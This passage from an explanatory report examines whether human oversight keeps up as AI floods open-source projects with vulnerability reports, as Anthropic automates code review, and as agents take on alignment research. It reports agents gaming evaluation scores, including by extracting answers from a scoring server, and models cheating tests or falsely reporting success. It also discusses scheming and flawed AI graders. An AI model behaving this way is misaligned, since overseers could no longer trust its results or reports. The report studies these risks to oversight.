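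The choice of count changes the trend as well as the total. VulnCheck emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. But Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck in September, that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. By that measure, maintainers have patched another 208 since then. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so both have an interest in how these numbers look. On either count, maintainers have patched only a small minority of the flaws reported to them.

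Anthropic has responded partly by passing the checking to open-source projects. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* concedes that many projects are already overwhelmed, and says the service is meant for those that can keep up with verified serious reports. In an earlier update quoted by longform.social, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

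AI could also write the patches, but these need checking too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading mid-2026 models to fix six complex, serious flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without breaking something else, and some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place. Newer models may do better, and most flaws are simpler than these six.

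### How curl changed its intake

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program and code library with billions of installations. In September 2025 its security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Several members would spend hours or days assessing a report.

At first, AI mostly produced false reports. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could return the next day with new accounts. He shamed others in public. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

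Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the false reports had practically disappeared by spring, but accurate ones replaced them in large numbers. These can take longer to assess because the team can't quickly dismiss them. For several days in October, curl received about 10 a day, according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 24 October 2026). That peak was roughly 20 times the rate a year earlier. The team had just published 24 flaws with one release, after pausing work on new reports for a few days to prepare the release.

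Stenberg described the curl team as overloaded, and since 26 October the project has required people to submit reports of low and medium severity in public. High and critical reports stay private until the team has a fix. More than 90% of submissions in recent years have been below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), he acknowledges that the change does not reduce the work on each report, but he hopes more people will share it. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before users have a fix. The project separately limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time.

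Soon afterwards, Anthropic sent curl 45 reports through OSS Scanner, which a curl maintainer had signed up for. Stenberg (2026) gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict of the curl team | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. But 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, so the reports were usually right that a bug existed but were a poor guide to which bugs threatened security. This also helps explain why maintainers complain even though Anthropic reports a 94.2% true positive rate. That rate counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix as true positives.

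The curl team had also raised its standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, so the same 45 reports might have produced more confirmed flaws a year earlier. This resembles U.S. Bank's decision to set its alerts according to its staffing, but differs in two important ways. Stenberg's reason for the stricter standard is that many AI-found flaws need combinations of options that no real user would choose. Curl also announced the change and publishes its verdicts, so outsiders can object if they think the team has dismissed a dangerous flaw, whereas nobody could object to the bank's suppression of alerts.

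Stenberg's slides list more than two dozen other projects that are struggling with reports, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Django. Nick Wellnhofer, the volunteer maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, went further than curl in June 2025. He was spending several hours a week on security reports, and decided to make them public immediately and fix them when he had time, like any other bug.

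### The National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database adds information such as severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. Many organisations use this information to decide what to patch first. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Cynet, and submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025.

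The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the database, had been working through a backlog since early 2024. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses and flaws in software it classes as critical. It still lists the others but does not schedule them for analysis.

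This triage is clearly labelled, so users can see which records nobody has analysed. But they have to judge those flaws themselves or rely on someone else's rating, and the finder's rating may be too high. Garrity compared Glasswing findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, users can't use severity scores to decide which to fix first.

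### What the exploited share means

Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of published software flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found evidence of first exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. The figure was 1.9% a year earlier and 2.7% at its peak in late 2023, according to The Next Web. Clubic reported in November that it was still near 1.4%.

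Exploited flaws increased by 10% on the previous half-year while published flaws increased by 45%, so the share of published flaws that were exploited fell even though the number rose. At 100,000 flaws a year, 1.4% is 1,400 exploited flaws. Attackers show little sign so far of moving faster. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, which VulnCheck describes as level with 2024 and 2025.

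These figures make triage attractive. A perfect sorting rule would let defenders ignore almost 99% of flaws, but none exists because nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose. Suppose a rule selects the riskiest tenth and catches 90% of the flaws that attackers later exploit. It would reduce the work from 100,000 flaws to 10,000 but would miss 140 of the 1,400 exploited flaws. Defenders also see only the attacks that somebody detects, so the true share of exploited flaws is higher than 1.4% by an unknown amount.

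The evidence on software flaws is very strong for the first two of the six steps to lost oversight, because the volume rose sharply and both finders and maintainers say they could not keep up. The third step, less examination of each case, is clear at the National Vulnerability Database, but the curl team still assesses every report. There is little evidence yet that dangerous flaws went unfixed because maintainers were overloaded, or that this led to large harm. The changes in intake would be easy to reverse, but experienced maintainers are hard to replace. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library for encrypted connections, will stop in April 2027, and *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 16 October 2026) calls it unlikely that a new team will simply appear. Stenberg does not link their departure to vulnerability reports.

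### Attackers do not wait

A coding agent that produces fewer changes leaves fewer mistakes for reviewers to catch, but a defender's scanner that finds fewer flaws leaves the rest in the software, where attackers can look for them with similar AI models. Limiting discovery to what maintainers can handle could therefore expose users to attacks that an earlier report would have prevented. Stenberg accepts this argument and thinks somebody else would probably have found the 45 problems in curl if Anthropic had not.

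How much this matters depends on how often different people find the same flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates in its ledger are not evidence that others found the flaws first, although VulnCheck treats them as a sign of this. Better evidence comes from Garrity, who found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Stenberg also sees several people submit the same flaw to curl after running the same tools. Attackers can run those tools too, but they do not report what they find.

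However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install a patch. If a team can assess ten reports a week and receives a hundred, a critical flaw may wait behind dozens of trivial ones. Publishing a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, which puts users who are slow to install the patch at greater risk.

Defenders have good reason to keep searching for flaws, but not to send maintainers every finding immediately. A company that runs a scanner can pay people to validate the results, then report the most dangerous flaws first and hold back minor ones until maintainers have time. Anthropic already prioritizes high- and critical-severity findings. That works only if the ratings are right, and maintainers judged almost half of the Glasswing findings they had rated to be below high severity.

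## Code review at Anthropic as AI-written changes multiplied

Unlike open-source maintainers, who can't control how many reports strangers send them, Anthropic runs the agents that write most of its code and could limit their output. Instead, it has let that output grow and redesigned its code review to need less human time. It has described the new process in unusual detail, but it also sells the models that write and review the code, so it benefits if other companies believe the process works.

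### How fast the volume grew

An engineer usually proposes a change to shared code in a pull request, where colleagues can see and discuss it. Merging the change adds it to the shared code. Anthropic has a monorepo, a single store that holds the code for many projects. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day into it in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September.

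The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the company's chart of daily merges, and his description of it shows that the two figures are not comparable. The numbers below come from his post, also called *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026).

| Time in 2026 | Changes merged per day |
|---|---|
| January (weekdays) | about 1,000 |
| Late May (weekdays) | about 3,000 |
| Mid-July (weekdays) | 6,000 to 8,000 |
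| Mid-August | over 10,000 |
| Early September | about 17,000 |
| 9 September | 30,401 |

The bar for 9 September is the highest in the chart, so Anthropic appears to have compared a monthly average with a single day's peak. The rise from May's average was about sevenfold by early September and about twelvefold at the peak. The unit of counting also changed during June and July, when Anthropic's engineers moved from pull requests to "change requests" in an in-house review system called Antique. If they split their work into smaller pieces there, the number of changes would have grown faster than the amount of code.

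Even a sevenfold rise in about four months is far more than hiring could match. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review had become a new bottleneck by about May, and cites Amdahl's law as the reason. Salesforce, a business software company, reports that when people went on reviewing everything, pull requests took longer to complete, even though AI helped its developers write code faster. Senior reviewers also analysed the pull requests less effectively because they kept switching between large changes.

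Anthropic calls its demand for merging code "practically infinite" and says that whenever it removes a bottleneck, the amount of code immediately grows. If so, extra reviewers might have helped only briefly, because new changes would soon have filled the added review capacity.

### The path of a change

The best account of the new process is about Claude Code, which has its own repository outside the monorepo. Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) describes the checks a typical change goes through.

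1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude tests the change and builds the program. A second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the code.
2. Automatic tests run on each platform that the program supports. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several AI agents search for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
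4. A separate AI review looks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from either AI review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier rates the risk of the change and requires zero, one or two human approvals.
6. The system repeats the tests with the change added to the latest shared code, because two changes that work separately can fail together.
7. The change goes out gradually. It starts behind a flag, a switch that can turn a feature off without a new release. Anthropic's employees try it first, then users who have chosen to receive the latest version, then everyone else.
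8. The author and an engineer on call watch for problems. They can turn off the flag, write a fix or revert the change, which means removing it from the shared code.

The fifth check is a form of triage, so it depends on the classifier's ratings being right. Anthropic limits the risk of a wrong rating by always requiring a person to review some parts of the code. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a critique by an outside developer who writes as paddo (2026), lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests among these parts. The rule for test files is especially important because an agent that could change them without review could weaken the checks on all later code.

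Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that agents commonly fix failed tests and respond to reviewers' comments before the pull request's author returns. This once led to a pull request going through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to reconsider the approach.

Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, says that people can run dozens or hundreds of agents at a time with automated testing, but only one or two without it, because they have to check everything themselves. Osmani recommends end-to-end tests, which carry out a whole task as a user would, such as buying something from a website. Property tests instead use thousands of generated inputs to check a rule that should always hold. A rule that a charge and an equal refund cancel out would have caught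 the billing defect that many participants missed in *Looks Fine to Me*, but somebody has to think of the rule. If an agent misunderstands the task and writes both the code and its tests, the tests may repeat the misunderstanding.

Anthropic tries to prevent security flaws in the same automated way. When an agent discovers a new type of flaw, Anthropic adds a rule against it to the instructions its coding agents read.

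### At most one person per change

The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, without any increase in reverts or incidents. Code review traditionally requires a second person, but at Anthropic automated checks replace that person for many changes. The author knows what the change is for, but is also the person who most wants to finish it, and is unlikely to notice if they have misunderstood the task. A second person could easily have caught the mistake in Knight Capital's failed update.

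The team tracks human effort by counting approvals and comments on each pull request and measuring how long it waits for a person. It tries to reduce all three as far as it can without raising the revert and incident rates. This rule is sensible if bad changes reliably lead to reverts or incidents. If many do not, the team could cut human review well below a safe level before either rate rose noticeably.

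The first results look good. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These figures don't cover the monorepo, where the 30,401 merges took place.

### What reverts can show

If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Both changes were somewhat larger, so the actual number may have risen or fallen slightly. Either way, the team merged at least twice as many changes, and the number of reverts did not come close to doubling.

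But a revert happens only if someone notices a defect, traces it to a change and decides to remove that change. Either better code or worse detection could therefore produce the same published result, as in this invented example.

| | June | September, with better code | September, with worse detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective changes | 100 | 120 | 200 |
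| Noticed and reverted | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Share reverted | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Defective changes that nobody noticed | 50 | 60 | 140 |

The revert rate could also fall for reasons unrelated to either. Agents make fixes easier to write, so engineers may repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. They can also disable the change with a feature flag. A larger share of trivial changes, such as text corrections, would lower the rate too.

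Better code is still a plausible explanation. Anthropic released several new models during those months, and AI reviewers now catch many mistakes before a merge. Users and automatic monitoring also find defects, so engineers don't have to catch them all by reading the code. But a security flaw can go unnoticed for years because the program works normally until someone attacks it.

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published in October 2026, used a wider set of measures. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary (Park, 2026), the researchers compared code by agents with code that the same person had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They counted reverts and code that engineers deleted within 90 days, including deletions to fix bugs. Counting deletions captures many defects that engineers repair without a revert. The researchers found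 no difference in either rate. This is useful evidence that agents' code was about as good as people's, but it does not show whether lighter review let more defects through in both.

Incidents are harder to overlook because something visibly breaks. At Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI began writing most new code. Incidents grew roughly in proportion, according to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. Each change was therefore about as safe as before, but customers faced more than twice as many incidents.

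Anthropic could have experienced engineers fully review a random sample of the changes merged without human approval, to look for defects that went unnoticed. U.S. Bank ran a similar check when it tested alerts just below its threshold.

### What AI review catches

*When AI builds itself* describes a test of Claude as a code reviewer on bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. All of these bugs had got past the checks in use at the time. Claude would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users.

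However, the retrospective test supports adding AI review to human review, not replacing people with it, because it included only bugs that earlier checks had missed. Suppose that people catch 80 of 100 serious bugs and the other 20 cause incidents. An AI reviewer that catches a third of those 20 would reduce the incidents to about 13 if people kept reviewing as before. If it replaced them, it would also have to catch more than 90% of the other 80 just to keep incidents at 20. The test did not measure how many of the bugs that people catch the AI would also catch. It also covered only models available by about May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

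The Claude Code team still tests its AI reviewer on past incidents. According to paddo, the team accepts a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the reviewer's score improves. This keeps the reviewer from getting worse at catching known kinds of failure, but the tests cannot measure how well it catches kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

Paddo's main criticism is that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. Five reviewers who each miss 30% of bugs would together miss about 0.2% if their mistakes were independent, but still 30% if they all missed the same bugs. Copies of one model will usually fall somewhere in between. In paddo's tests, one Claude model failed the same two checks on a coding task in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

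To see what Claude misses in practice, paddo examined a log of reviews from 20 September to 27 October 2026. In 51 cases, another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had, and in 29 of those it found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment system timed out, and another let one user read another's files.

This is weak evidence about how often Claude misses serious bugs. The 51 reviews included repeated reviews of the same change, and the serious bugs came from about ten changes. A single large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. Paddo had also set Claude to medium effort. A small AI model compiled the counts, and paddo only spot-checked them. Claude also decided which of the other models' findings were real, and rejected about a quarter of them.

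The log also has no comparison group. A second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, and Claude might have found just as many if another model had reviewed the code first. Still, adding another company's model costs little compared with a person's time, and it makes shared mistakes less likely. It does not help with unwritten requirements, which every model may miss.

### Human attention as the limit

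*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agent activity each employee has to supervise. It found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1. The study counted only sessions that employees had started themselves, added up the time of all the agents in each session, and assumed a 40-hour week for every employee.

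*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates, for each department, how long someone reading 250 words a minute would take to read everything an employee's agents produced in a week.

| Department | Hours to read one week of an employee's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

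A week has 168 hours, so an engineer could not read it all even without sleeping. Keeping up with one engineer's agents would take more than ten people reading full time. Much of this output is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, such as drafts or records of failed attempts. But 250 words a minute is a normal speed for reading prose, and checking code for subtle defects is far slower.

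*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Human attention therefore limits this part of the company's work. The waiting is not evidence of careful review, because people may have been in a meeting or busy with other agents. One employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible".

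Agents also make it hard to decide what to look at first. One engineer compared them to children who are as upset about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. Hochstein argues that agents communicate urgency badly because they have a poor model of what the engineer is doing. If every request seems urgent, the engineer has to open each one to find the few that are important, which leaves less attention for review.

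Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. This "meta-work" includes writing instructions for agents, having one agent review another's work and setting up dashboards to track them. It rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions, and was highest in infrastructure teams, at 29%. An automated classifier produced these figures from one-line summaries of 2,000 sampled chats, so they do not measure the share of working hours. Some meta-work improves oversight, for example when a dashboard shows that an agent is failing. But it can also let one person run more agents, which adds to the work that needs checking.

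### Google DeepMind's figure

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The two companies' figures measure different things, so the 88% doesn't necessarily mean far more human involvement than Anthropic wants. If an engineer asked an agent for a change and corrected its approach halfway through, that change would presumably count towards Google DeepMind's 88%, but at Anthropic it could merge without human approval if the classifier rated it as low risk.

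Steering can prevent an agent from solving the wrong problem, but it is less useful against defects, which someone has to look for in the finished code. The 88% figure does not measure how many finished changes anyone read, so it cannot establish which company reviews more carefully.

Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, despite the amount of code AI was writing. Anthropic says its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A company that relaxes review to merge more code may therefore see a much smaller increase in productivity than in merged code, while each extra change can still introduce a defect.

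### Could people take review back?

Anthropic's figures show the first two of the six steps to lost oversight. Its workforce roughly tripled in a year, according to Park, but weekday merges in the monorepo rose about seventeenfold between January and early September. The third step, less human examination of each action, is explicit policy for Claude Code. Total examination may still have increased, because every change now goes through several AI reviews. Nothing comparable replaced the missing human scrutiny in the Lavender and U.S. Bank cases. On the fourth step, the revert figures are mildly reassuring but cannot rule out a growing number of unnoticed defects.

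The evidence on the fifth step, that the change becomes hard to reverse, is mixed. Anthropic could immediately set its classifier to require human review of every code change. At 6 minutes each, reviewing 17,000 changes a day would take 1,700 hours, or about 210 people working eight hours on nothing else. At half an hour each, it would take more than 1,000 people, and Quiroz-Gutierrez says the company has just over 3,500 employees. Full human review would be expensive but possible if the changes were small, but if they were large, the company would have to merge much less code.

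Expertise would be slower to restore. Wang and colleagues say that code review spreads knowledge of the code through the team as well as finding defects. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. That was already true of many large programs before AI, but engineers who read less code will understand less of it. By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

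Anthropic is also hiring fewer people who could learn to become reviewers. The share of junior employees among new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%. For now, Anthropic can hire experienced engineers from elsewhere. But Hochstein points out that senior engineers start as junior ones, so if the whole industry cut junior hiring, it would eventually run out of people with the judgement that review requires.

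None of this evidence links the reduction in human review to a major failure, the sixth step. Gradual release and quick rollback make such a failure less likely, because engineers can undo most changes before they reach every user. They protect less against a flaw that leaks private data, since a rollback can't retrieve what has already leaked.

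## Automated alignment research and the checking of its results

Anthropic's agents write code and do research, including alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and how to tell whether they do. Alignment researchers design training methods that make models more honest and tests for deception, and they develop arguments about whether a model is safe to release. A faulty test for deception can have wider effects than a code change that breaks one program, because the test can mislead researchers about every model they use it on.

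AI companies want agents to do alignment research mainly because qualified people are scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more urgent reason in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* If AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on people, those people may not have time to finish it.

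### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether AI agents could do alignment research on their own. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

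Researchers score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's performance, *C* is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels, and *S* is the strong model's performance when trained on the weak model's labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, recovering 23% of the gap brings the strong model to 64.6%, and recovering 97% brings it to 79.4%.

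The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as agents, then recovered 97% within five days, using 800 hours of work in total and costing about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum.

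People still chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because success has a single objective measure.

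The 97% also overstates how well the methods work elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to that test. On new data, their best method recovered 94% of the gap in a maths task and 47% in a coding task. The second-best recovered 75% in maths but made performance worse in coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Performance rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They tested only one method in this trial and suspect that they set it up poorly.

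### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. In the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. In the coding task, the strong model was supposed to predict whether programs were correct, but an agent ran the programs against tests instead. Agents also trained the same model many times with different random starting conditions and kept the version that happened to score highest.

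In another trick, an agent extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new prediction was right.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating. But researchers can disqualify an entry only if they recognise the cheating, so a person still had to check how the agent got its result, even when that result had a numerical score.

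Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions still took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if companies reward agents only for higher scores, because the methods could become too strange for people to follow.

### What is cheap to check and what is not

| Claim | How someone can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
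| A training method raises a score | Run it again and test it on new data | Whether the score measures the right thing |
| A formal proof is valid | Have a computer verify every step | Whether its assumptions describe a real AI system |
| An experiment explains why a model misbehaves | Repeat it and test new predictions | Whether more capable models work the same way |
| A model is safe to release | Have experts look for bad assumptions and missing dangers | Whether they have overlooked something, which may become clear only after release |

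Checks that take little effort let a few people handle many results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a follow-up to the April experiment in which the researchers asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception, leaking private information and telling users what they want to hear. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods. At an hour each, one person would need about 200 eight-hour days to examine them all. But the researchers could triage the methods by ranking them by score and concentrating on the best few.

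The best method for each kind of misbehaviour closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. All ten methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. In a smaller trial, agents that optimised a single test did not find methods that generalised, so the choice of tests mattered a great deal.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best methods scored higher on all seven problems the researchers worked on. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. The difference in cost is clearer, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing for its experiments, and a researcher cost $150. At those rates, an hour of a researcher's checking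 costs about as much as 37 hours of an agent's work.

Checking a safety argument can take a lot of work. In May 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August edition. Its reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Although the reviewers had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data, they still had to decide the question by judgement.

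### Carlsmith's plan to start with checkable work

Carlsmith's April 2025 essay considers how AI could do alignment research as well as the best human experts without putting people at risk. Efforts to automate this research could fail because people can't evaluate the work, because the AI sabotages it, or because companies don't give the effort enough time, staff and computing power.

Some kinds of alignment research are harder to evaluate than others. Some research aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model gives honest answers. Most empirical science has no single number to improve, but researchers can repeat experiments and test predictions, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research, which includes philosophy, long-range forecasting and much of the work of building an overall safety argument. People can evaluate it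 only by thinking and arguing, and they often continue to disagree.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. Researchers could, for example, plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people spot them. They could also test whether physicists with no background in string theory can reproduce recent results in that field with help from an AI that has had no access to those results. Carlsmith concedes that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy and forecasting, because experts in those fields agree less about the right answers.

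He also finds commercial incentives somewhat reassuring. Companies that want AI to develop drugs or business strategies need to evaluate its work too, and their solutions may also work for safety research, but they could arrive too late. Companies can usually try again after a failed drug project or training run, whereas a flawed safety argument could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

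The possibility of scheming makes review harder. A manager who reviews code may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that an employee has hidden on purpose. Reviewers of a scheming AI would need much higher standards, and the AI might also hold back good work it could do. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. If an AI system might be scheming, he would use it only temporarily and only for work that people can check robustly.

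Carlsmith thinks people need not approve every step. Agents could continue their research while people evaluated it and stepped in when they found a problem. Review would then no longer hold up the research, but this is safe only if the reviewers keep up. If they fall six months behind, the agents will have built six months of further research on results that nobody has examined.

### Research that looks right and is wrong

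Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) that automating alignment research could end badly even if no agent is scheming. They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is consistently wrong in the same direction. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the agents learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, and the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss.

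Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the file name could work out that it is being tested. Throughput pressure makes both kinds of mistake harder to catch.

Sound studies can together lead to a false conclusion if researchers overlook what the studies have in common. Suppose ten tests each have a 50% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about 1 in 1,000. But suppose all ten also rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and every test clears the model if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong is then about 1 in 10, roughly a hundred times higher. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and shared assumptions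 are harder to spot when there are more studies.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research because it resembles physics or biology, and because experiments on AI models are fast. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science corrects its errors by trying ideas and seeing them fail, which researchers cannot safely do with a powerful model that might be dangerous. They also argue that work that looks easy to check contains many small judgements, such as which bad behaviours to test for.

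Each position is reasonable at a different stage. Research on weak models can fail safely, as it did when the April method produced no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. The objection is much stronger if researchers have to decide whether to release a model more capable than any they have tested, and can't test it in the dangerous situations first.

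There is already some evidence that AI models sometimes present failure as success. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These figures come from the developers' own evaluations, which Bowkis and colleagues cite. They do not measure how often a wrong research result survives careful review, and Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate this.

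### When a result becomes a tool

In most fields, a wrong result eventually conflicts with something in the world. Alignment researchers may instead build a wrong result into the tools they use to look for problems. This could happen in four steps.

1. Agents develop a way to train an AI grader, and researchers accept it because the grader does well on questions with known answers.
2. The company uses the grader on work that nobody can score directly, such as research plans or safety arguments.
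3. Developers train the next agents to satisfy the grader, so those agents learn to produce work with flaws that the grader overlooks.
4. Those agents help to design the tests for their own successors.

Anthropic has proposed something close to the first two steps. It suggests that if agents found much better methods of weak-to-strong supervision, the company could use those methods to train agents to evaluate research that is harder to verify. Bowkis and colleagues describe the later steps, in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. They warn that a flaw in a measure designed by agents would affect all the research that relies on it.

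When few candidates are good, even a test with a small error rate can accept more bad candidates than good ones. Suppose agents propose 1,000 methods for removing deception, and ten of them work. A test passes all ten but also passes 2% of the methods that don't work, or about 20. About two thirds of the accepted methods are then useless. A second test might not catch any of those 20 if agents built it on the same faulty idea as the first.

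Chen and colleagues ran a small-scale test of one AI model shaping its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

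Both percentages come from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through difficult conversations and scores its behaviour. If Petri does not detect some kind of misbehaviour, neither figure will reflect it. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new for any test to exist. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would persist through extensive further training on other tasks.

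The same process can improve safety. A sound grader would help people find mistakes that they now miss, and would give the next grader a better starting point. Companies already depend on flawed tests designed by human researchers, but automation lets others build on a flawed test more quickly, before anyone discovers the flaw.

### What now limits research

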